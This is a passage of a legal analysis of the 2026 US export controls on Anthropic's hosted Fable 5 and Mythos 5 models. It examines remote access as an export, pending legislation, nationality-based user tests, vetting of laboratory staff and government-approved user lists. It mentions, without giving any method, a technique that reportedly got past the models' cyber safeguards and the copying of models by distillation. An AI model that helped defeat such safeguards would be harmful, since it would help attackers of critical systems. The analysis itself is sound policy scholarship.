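The second way that using a hosted model could be an export is if the provider releases the model's technology to a foreign person. Under BIS's *Release*, section 734.15, an inspection counts only if it "reveals" technology or source code, and a chat window reveals neither the weights nor the code. The customer gets a password or an API key, a code that identifies the customer's software to the provider, and the EAR restrict passwords that lead to an unauthorized release. But the password or key gives access only to an account on the service, not to the model's files. In the Lambda case, by contrast, the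 dongles unlocked programs that the customers already had.

BIS has also advised companies on cloud computing, where a provider runs software or stores data for customers on its own machines. It has issued three opinions:

- In January 2009, BIS (2009) answered a letter about companies that rented out computing capacity for storing data or running set programs. It concluded that providing this capacity was a service outside the EAR. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud*, BIS added that the provider is not the exporter of whatever its users choose to send.
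- In January 2011, BIS built on that opinion in a second one about deemed exports.
- In November 2014, BIS (2014) considered an online store whose customers never download an application and instead use all its features in the cloud. BIS's answer, as DeButts (2014) quotes it, was that no software had been exported and there was therefore "no basis for a license requirement".

The 2014 case closely resembles hosted AI, because a Fable 5 subscriber also uses all the features of a program that runs on someone else's computer. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on the three opinions, and that BIS still had them on its website after it sent the June letter.

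Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) warned that the first two opinions dealt with only a few scenarios, and an agency can change its position. The 2009 opinion also protects a provider only if the provider does not itself export controlled software or technology. A company that rents out servers mostly processes what its customers bring, whereas an AI provider's own system can generate technical knowledge its customers never had. That difference is a reason to control certain answers, but not the rest of the service.

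The definition of release is another difficulty for the government. When BIS revised its export definitions in 2016, it said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review uses this explanation against the June order. An engineer who has permission to open a controlled file but never does has potential access, and a Fable 5 subscriber has less access than that to the weights.

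One argument for the government's position is that what makes a frontier model dangerous does cross the border. Reddie describes it as access to a capability, whereas the law is written around possession of a technology. A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a network may have little use for the weights if it can get the same help through a chat window. Hosted access also saves it the cost of the computers needed to run the model. The provider can close the account, but by then the user may have what they wanted.

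This is a good argument for giving the government some power over hosted access, but it does not show that Congress has already granted that power. An American engineer who answers a foreign client's questions by telephone is also selling a capability. The engineer may need a license for a particular answer, but few people would say that the engineer had exported all of their expertise.

The government's other argument is that users can copy a model by questioning it. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has its own weights but takes on some of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have extracted its models' capabilities in this way. On this view, a provider that lets people around the world use its model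 is gradually releasing the model's abilities to them.

Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a release, by analogy with ordinary software. The EAR exclude machine-readable object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can, slowly and with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from it.

The comparison with object code works better inside the United States than abroad. Sending object code to Toronto is still an ordinary export, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. But someone in Toronto who uses a hosted model does not receive the program itself.

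Distillation also takes a great many questions. The risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk use, or on customers connected to rival laboratories, but a French accountant who asks a few questions a day is not distilling Fable 5. If that risk made access an export, access to every hosted model would be an export, including the many that Commerce did not restrict.

The EAR's wording and BIS's past explanations together give the government a weak case that using a hosted model exports it. Reuters reported in June that export control experts agreed, saying that companies generally provide models by remote access, which the regulations do not control.

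### Single answers

Rozenshtein raises the narrower possibility that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology. The EAR already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information necessary to develop or use such items counts as technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might qualify. They would clearly have been released, because the user would have the text on the screen.

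This theory avoids most of the problems with the running model. It does not require the weights to move, and it is consistent with the cloud opinions because the provider would be exporting its own technology. It would also apply to a human expert who emailed the same explanation.

But this theory covers very little of what people do with a model. A recipe, a translation or a repair to a shopping website is not controlled technology. An answer that only repeats published information would usually fall outside the EAR as well. To use the theory, Commerce would have to say which controlled items concerned it and what kinds of answers were necessary to make or use them. Lutnick's letter did neither and instead required a license for the two models as a whole.

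The government could defend a complete ban as a precaution. If nobody can predict which answers will contain controlled technology, and the safeguards can't be trusted to stop them, the only safe course is to stop all answers. Rozenshtein observes that this makes the legal question depend on whether the safeguards work, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. The ban was out of proportion to the danger if the Amazon technique produced only help available elsewhere, as Anthropic said, but it is easier to defend if the technique opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, as some officials said.

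The theory therefore fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5. Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 so that approved users could get detailed help with vulnerabilities, and some of that help might well count as controlled technology. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block such help. Even for Mythos 5, though, Harvard Law Review sees a problem with the 2016 explanation, because a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written, and that is not a release.

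Mayer Brown thinks Commerce may have wanted only to address the models' offensive output, without claiming power over AI models generally. If so, Commerce used much broader wording than it needed.

### Four users

The cases of four people show how the theories differ in practice. Suppose the weights are on a server in Virginia and count as technology, and the June letter is in force. The first three people only use the hosted service. The fourth works for Anthropic in San Francisco and has permission to open the weights.

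| Person | If the weights are the export | If the running model is the export | If single answers are the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian developer in Toronto | No license needed | License needed for any use | License needed for answers containing controlled technology |
| Canadian on a work visa in San Jose | No license needed | License needed for any use, as a deemed export to Canada | License needed for the same answers, as deemed exports to Canada |
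| US citizen in Paris | No license needed | Depends on whether use counts as sending the model abroad or as releasing it | License needed for the same answers, as exports to France |
| Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic | License needed to open the file, as a deemed export to India | License needed for any use, as a deemed export to India | License needed for the same answers, as deemed exports to India |

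The Canadian in San Jose is a harder case for the government than the Canadian developer in Toronto, whose answers at least leave the United States. Because nothing leaves the country in the San Jose case, the government has to rely entirely on the deemed-export rule and show that the session released technology. The 2016 explanation and the exclusion for object code are both obstacles to that argument.

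The order was broader than either side's description of it. Anthropic and most officials described it as covering foreign nationals, which would exclude Americans abroad, but Lutnick also required a license for exports to "any destination worldwide". If remote use counts as sending the model to the user's location, an American who flew from Ohio to Paris would lose access on landing and regain it on returning home. If remote use counts only as a release, the American would keep access throughout, because a release to a US citizen is not a release to a foreign person. Anthropic could not have known from the letter which interpretation to enforce.

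Commerce doesn't need a new theory about hosted access to find a release when the Indian engineer opens the weights file. But the 2016 explanation suggests that there has been no release if the engineer has permission to open the file and never does.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Commerce could have avoided some of these problems by putting frontier models on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, ECCN 0Y521, which BIS could use once it had worked out which technical features made a model worrying. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered. But it would still be unclear whether someone who uses a listed model remotely is receiving an export.

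The House of Representatives tried to settle this question five months before the Anthropic order. On January 12, 2026, it passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add "remote access" to ECRA as a separate activity that BIS can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The bill would cover such use only if the Commerce Secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licenses for remote access and punish violations. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about planned rules and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

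Under the bill, BIS could require a license for the Canadian in Toronto, a foreign person using an item in Virginia, without claiming that the model had moved. It could also require one for the Canadian in San Jose, because the definition does not require the user to be abroad. The new power would not cover the American in Paris, who is not a foreign person. The deemed-export rule would still apply if the Indian engineer opened the weights, although remote use from another building could also count as remote access.

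The bill's supporters were mainly thinking of rented computer chips. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2026), its sponsor, Mike Lawler, complained that China could use American technology through the cloud because export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Bill Huizenga said that someone who cannot buy a technology should not be able to rent it. Michael Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese company renting a cluster of advanced chips in a foreign data center, but he also mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which could include a model like Mythos 5.

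Baumgartner told the House that the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. But the text the House passed refers to "a foreign person" without limiting the country, so a Commerce Secretary could use it to impose the same kind of worldwide restriction that Lutnick imposed in June, this time with clear authority.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access today. If "export" already included remote use, Congress would not need to add it as a separate activity. The size of the House vote, which Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) gives as 369 to 22, adds some weight to this argument. Crowell & Moring also notes that cloud companies have built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the understanding that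 remote use is not an export.

The evidence helps Anthropic's side but is not decisive. A vote by one chamber in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power the government already has. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Lawler's statement hurt the government's case more because it described a gap in the law itself.

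BIS has since dealt with part of the problem without the bill. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing power requires licenses for shipping chips to data centers that will serve certain customers, so BIS did not have to call the renting itself an export (Legal 500, *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026). That approach does not work for a model that never leaves its developer's servers, because there is no shipment to license.

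The bill has not become law. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported in mid-November that it had yet to pass the Senate, where David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons are backing their own version. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

Congress may pass something narrower first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add several chip bills to the annual defense bill after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three of them. One, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely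 in overseas data centers. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three. If the defense bill passes in this form, it will create new law on remote access to chips but leave the law on remote access to models as unclear as it was in June.

### Why sanctions law is no easy substitute

The government also has powers that do not depend on the meaning of "export". Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency and then restrict transactions with foreigners and dealings in property in which they have an interest. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses this law to run most US sanctions. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so it does not have to prove that an item crossed a border.

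Harvard Law Review concludes that the government's case for using IEEPA against Fable 5 would have been even shakier than its case under the EAR. One difficulty is finding an existing emergency that fits. The closest candidate is Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. The order was designed for technology coming into the United States, and under it, agencies determine which countries or people are adversaries, so it would be hard to stretch it to cover a Canadian subscriber to an American service. The president could declare a new emergency, but would then have to explain why access by people in friendly countries was part of it.

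OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so Treasury would have needed another way of proceeding.

The most serious obstacle is the Berman Amendment, a provision of IEEPA that stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials". Congress passed it to keep sanctions from interfering with the exchange of information and ideas. A model's answers are mostly text, and one customer's lawsuit against the June order argues that Fable 5 and its output qualify. Nobody has yet established whether a system that writes new text on request is informational material in the way a book or a film is.

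Harvard Law Review describes the Berman Amendment's exemption for informational material as a limit on IEEPA but not on the EAR. That overstates Commerce's power, at least under the first of Lutnick's two grounds. Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power on any technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which includes the Berman Amendment. If Fable 5 is informational material, the exemption that would block sanctions also blocks an interim control. Commerce would then have to rely on section 744.22 alone, and on the risk that a subscriber in Toronto was acting for a foreign military intelligence service.

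## Nationality as the test of who may use a model

A government that wants to restrict hosted access needs a way to tell permitted users from forbidden ones. Commerce's June letter relied on the EAR's term "foreign person", which depends on citizenship or immigration status. Anthropic's terms of service instead excluded customers in certain places and, from September 2025, companies with certain owners.

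### Citizenship, location and ownership

| Test | What the provider must check | Whom it misses | Whom it wrongly shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship or residence status | A US passport, green card or proof of asylum for each person | An American working for a foreign intelligence service, or anyone using an American's login | A Canadian nurse, or a French engineer working at an Ohio hospital on a visa |
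| Physical location | Internet address, billing address, phone number | A user who disguises their location, or a foreign agent living in a permitted country | An American traveling in an excluded country, or a dissident who lives there |
| Ownership or control of the user's company | Company registration and the chain of shareholders up to the final parent | Individuals with personal accounts, and companies whose owners are hidden | Staff of a Swedish manufacturer that a Chinese group has bought |

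Location is the easiest of these to check, because a provider's servers receive an internet address with every request. But users can easily fake their location with a virtual private network, a service that makes traffic appear to come from another country.

*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that firms from excluded countries, including China, were getting around Anthropic's location rule in a different way, by using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore extended the ban to any organization subject to control from an excluded country, wherever it operates. The ban includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

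Anthropic's reason for excluding Chinese-owned companies was that Chinese law can compel them to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their employees want and wherever their offices are. Anthropic also feared that these companies would use its models to train their own. Because the legal argument is about who can give a company orders, it justifies excluding a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore while serving a Chinese citizen who works for a Singaporean one.

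The 50% line is clear, but a shareholder can control a company with a smaller stake. Anthropic's rule also covers such control, although Anthropic does not explain in the statement how it would recognize it. A provider would have to look into board seats, loans and side agreements, many of which are private.

Under the EAR, a business incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, whoever owns it. The Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company would therefore have passed the June letter's test, although any foreign persons on its staff would have failed. Anthropic's 2025 rule, however, excludes the whole subsidiary, including its American staff.

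None of the tests works well for the South Korean telecommunications company whose suspected ties to China worried officials in the spring. The company passes a location test that permits South Korea, and it fails an ownership test only if the ties amount to control. It fails the foreign-person test, but so does every other company organized in South Korea.

### Sorting hundreds of millions of users

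Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people". Most online services let people open accounts with an email address and a payment card, neither of which shows the holder's citizenship.

Anthropic had already begun to check some users' identities. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* dates the first checks on consumer accounts to April 2026, two months before the order. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user needs a physical government ID with a photo, such as a passport or driver's license, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or digital IDs. Someone verifying an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

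These checks establish who someone is, but the June order required Anthropic to know whether they were a foreign person. A French engineer on a work visa in California can hold the same kind of driver's license as an American neighbor. A foreign passport doesn't prove that its owner is a foreign person either, because the owner may have a green card or asylum. A US passport is good proof, but many Americans don't have one. Anthropic would have had to accept birth certificates, naturalization papers, green cards and asylum decisions, and have people able to judge the doubtful ones.

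Anthropic shut the models off less than five hours after the letter arrived. Reviewing the doubtful cases alone would probably have taken much longer. If 100 million people sent in documents and one case in fifty needed five minutes of a person's attention, the review would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year.

Business customers are harder to check because the provider often can't see who is sending a prompt. A company's software sends prompts using the company's key, and the person behind them may be an employee, a contractor or a member of the public using the company's website. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that compliance could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model. It advised them to find out which of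 their systems could call the two models, including through aliases and automatic fallbacks, and which foreign employees used those systems.

Michael Volkov, a former federal prosecutor, told Oninvest that the worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's own operational failure, because the company should have foreseen the risk and had no technical system for identifying foreign nationals. The criticism is fair for employees, because an employer can find out their status. Anthropic could also have asked large business customers in advance to certify which of their users were US persons. The White House had threatened export controls only weeks earlier. But preparing for the general public would have meant collecting immigration papers from a vast number of people before any rule required them.

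Such a collection would also be a privacy risk. Anthropic's contractor, Persona Identities, already holds the ID images and selfies, and Gadget Review reports that it also collects biometric templates of users' facial geometry. TechRadar found that some users worry about how the companies will store and use their data. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data and to share it only with its fraud-prevention partners or when valid legal process requires it. A nationality check would add millions of people's immigration status to the records a government could demand. Some refugees and visa holders would probably give up access to the model rather than disclose their status.

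### What foreign staff can reach

A laboratory can identify the foreign nationals among its employees much more easily than among its customers, but excluding employees does more damage to its work. On the night of the order, Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. They lost access to models they had helped build, although Commerce later exempted them. According to New York Times reporting relayed by NDTV, management changed its explanation to staff several times that week. Some heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw.

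Employees have access to much more than subscribers do. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists model weights, source code and unreleased models, which are usually more capable than the public versions and have fewer restrictions. Some employees also test for dangerous capabilities by trying to get a model to help with, say, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. If the model provides that help, a foreign researcher who reads the answer may have received a deemed export.

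Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had floated a general ban on foreign employees of US laboratories using frontier models, and that industry objections kept it out of the June 2 executive order. Ten days later, the Anthropic letter made other companies fear a ban again. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026), which also draws on The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere.

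The industry's argument rests on how many AI researchers come from abroad. Just Security, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had done their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

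Neither figure shows how many people a ban on foreign persons would affect. The 70% includes Americans who studied abroad, as well as naturalized citizens and green-card holders, whom the EAR do not treat as foreign. The share of foreign persons among leading researchers is therefore lower than 70%, perhaps much lower, but they could still include people whom a laboratory would struggle to replace. The laboratories have not published figures for their own staff.

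### Spies, pressure and the wrong line

The security case for watching laboratory staff is strong. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The Justice Department had originally charged Ding with taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for Chinese companies.

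In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege, in a filing described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, that the engineer had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged the engineer to return to the kingdom and join an AI initiative there. They also allege that the arrest came three days before the engineer's one-way flight to Riyadh. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

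A foreign government can also pressure people who never meant to spy, for example through relatives at home. Anthropic warned investors in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing that state-backed actors could pressure its staff after they join. It also said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

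Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, claiming to be "90% sure" that Chinese spies already work at both companies. Coxon calls for mandatory background checks and possibly hiring rules like those of defense contractors. The article gives no evidence for the 90% figure, which is Coxon's personal estimate. Coxon also says the laboratories do minimal vetting. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk, and Constantin reports that the company has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs watching its own staff.

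However, several of these cases count against using "foreign person" as the test. The OpenAI engineer had a green card, so the EAR would have treated the engineer like an American, and the June order would not have barred the engineer from using Anthropic's models. The same is true of a defendant in a separate case involving Google, whom the U.S. District Court, Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026) describes as an Iranian national and former lieutenant in Iran's army who became a permanent resident in about 2019. An applicant with a convincing false American identity would also pass the test, while a Canadian researcher on a work visa whom nobody suspects of anything would fail it.

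A stricter rule, limited to US citizens, would have excluded both permanent residents. It would also exclude many more people who have done nothing wrong, while still allowing access to citizens who are disloyal or in debt. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had argued in April for a faster path to citizenship for foreign hires, whom she called a "national strategic asset." That would keep talent in the country, but becoming a citizen would not put a person's relatives abroad beyond the reach of foreign police.

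Excluding people can also harm security if they take their knowledge to a rival. Just Security argues that harsh rules would drive researchers to China, which recruits them from abroad through its Qiming program. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warns that research grant applicants rejected on security grounds can seek money elsewhere, including from hostile governments. This is plausible, but Just Security doesn't estimate how many people would leave. Many would presumably go to Canada or Britain, which would hurt American companies without helping China much.

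### Vetting by access

Just Security proposes that the government publish a framework for vetting, so that laboratories don't have to guess the rules from letters to individual companies. The framework would build on technology control plans, which defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. BIS advises that such plans include physical and information security, personnel screening, training, regular self-evaluation and management support. Just Security adds that AI laboratories should log employees' prompts to their internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, and an ordinary company's logs of who opened which file would not capture this.

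The depth of the vetting would depend on the harm an employee could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted parties.
- Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related and cyber tests would get a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. For the most sensitive jobs, it would resemble the process for a government security clearance, with detailed questionnaires and continuing checks on foreign influence and money troubles.

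The contact review has a precedent in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons exports. Under Section 126.18, nationality alone does not bar access. In certain cases, the section lets a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals.

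A review of this kind might have found the OpenAI engineer's alleged messages with a Saudi royal, which a check of immigration status could not, but only if the job was sensitive enough to require a review. Dwoskin and colleagues describe the job as mid-level, and a person can put a recorder in a conference room without having access to a model. The review could also become a nationality test in practice. A researcher who calls parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so the result depends on whether the reviewer treats family ties as a danger in themselves.

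### What employment law allows

Federal law limits which workers a laboratory can exclude in the name of export compliance. The Immigration and Nationality Act, in 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, forbids most employers from rejecting or firing "protected individuals" because of their citizenship status. The term covers US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. It leaves out permanent residents who do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

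The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes anyone who is a "protected individual" under the Immigration and Nationality Act, so a laboratory doesn't need a deemed-export license for them. The act allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship when another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires it, but the EAR don't require a company to hire only citizens. A laboratory that advertised a research job for "US citizens only" and cited export controls would probably be breaking the law.

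Workers on temporary visas have less protection, because the ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't cover them. A laboratory may therefore turn down an applicant whose job would need a deemed-export license. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, and it protects noncitizens too. A company that barred everyone of Chinese descent, including naturalized Americans, from using its best model could not cite the EAR as a defense, because the EAR treat naturalized Americans like any other Americans.

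State law affects how laboratories vet applicants. Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because applicants should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves.

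Federal agencies could take over part of this work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the Anthropic letter, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as something these partnerships "may include", but does not require agencies to vet anyone or companies to take part.

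Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation about an employee's access. This would reduce the conflict with California's disclosure rules, but an employee could then lose an important part of their job because of evidence they cannot see or answer. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else.

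Vetting would not replace licenses for work that involves controlled technology. The EAR let companies release some of this technology to nationals of partner countries without a license, but they have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one person and includes a resume, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. The weapons rules are stricter, because the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, laboratories may have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work. Passing the vetting would not lift such a restriction, because it depends on nationality.

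## Government lists of approved users

A list of approved organizations avoids most of the difficulty of checking nationality. The provider knows its customers by name before it opens an account, and each customer can take responsibility for its own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI already ran such lists before June 2026 and largely chose the members themselves. By August, the White House and the Commerce Department had a large say in who was included, and they had published almost nothing about how they decided.

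### Glasswing and Daybreak

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to large companies, including Apple, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also gave the model to roughly 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. It chose organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not name the organizations.

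According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, other organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and the company was working on a formal application program but had not announced a date. OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organizations, and had made a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for those it approved. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI also had a consortium called Daybreak, similar to Glasswing, for its own cybersecurity model.

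Companies that run their own lists of approved users also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic was deciding which businesses would get a security tool that their competitors could not buy, and one founding member of Glasswing, Amazon Web Services, belongs to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The government was also involved in the selection. According to Herrera and Nolan, it had approved many of the recipients before it fell out with Anthropic over others that the company added.

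### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. He had planned to sign it in late May but canceled, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects". Officials had considered mandatory government approval of new models, and an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The final version made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days at most. David Sacks, who had reportedly objected to the president in person, called the shorter period "a game changer". In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks explained that laboratories could fit 30 days into their existing pre-launch preparations.

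The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several agencies to design a framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified test of hacking ability;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
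- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get the model early.

The order puts the 30-day review before the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. A developer that follows the order therefore gives its model first to the government, then to partners the government has helped choose, and then to everyone else. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before its public release.

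The order also does not define a trusted partner or require one to be American. It says only that early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A separate passage directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Section 3(c) of the order is the basis for calling the framework voluntary. It provides that nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Officials cannot cite the section as authority for licensing, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws, as another clause of the order confirms. Commerce therefore did not breach the order's wording when it used export control law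 against Anthropic ten days later.

But it undercut the order's promise. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the two "a stark contradiction".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme misses dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about the models in federal computer systems gives hackers a new target.

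### Annex A

On June 26, two weeks after Commerce imposed the controls on Anthropic, Lutnick wrote to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter's main provisions. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an attachment, Annex A, or to their foreign national employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again.

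Annex A listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fatimah (2026) reported the next day, in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, that it was unclear which institutions were on the list. According to The State of AI, Lutnick also noted that he could change the list at any time and reimpose the license requirement.

Annex A's main legal effect was to let foreign staff at the listed US companies use Mythos 5, for example a German engineer at a Texas power utility. The June 12 letter had never restricted a US company whose users were all Americans working in the United States. But Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, and Annex A gave it a set of customers it could serve without checking anyone's nationality, so in practice the annex became the list of who could use the model.

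Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to have Mythos 5. Semafor quotes no explanation of what made a partner trusted, or of whether the safeguards were Anthropic's or the partners'.

The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the June 12 license requirement still applied to it. For the next few days, approved organizations could use the model that Anthropic supplied with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while the public could not use Fable 5, which had them. This makes sense if the danger depends mostly on who the user is. Anthropic had always given the Mythos models to selected organizations, whereas no list could cover a consumer product with hundreds of millions of users. Commerce dropped the controls on both models on June 30, so Annex A had legal force for only four days.

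### GPT-5.6

Also on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office had asked OpenAI to limit the release, but there was no export control letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

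Accounts of the government's part in choosing the 20 partners differ. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. The company has also said that it shares names and the government gives feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Feedback could mean a comment or a veto, and none of these accounts mentions a customer whom officials turned away.

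The restriction covered Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, so the case for restricting Terra to approved users looks weak. However, OpenAI also reported that all three models got much better at hacking tasks when they had more time to reason.

Sol did not reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Cyber Critical". In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI wanted a phased release anyway, because testing cannot cover every way people might use a model. But the company objected to the government's process becoming "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

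On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, as the Center for American Progress notes. That was twelve days after the preview began.

### Gold Eagle

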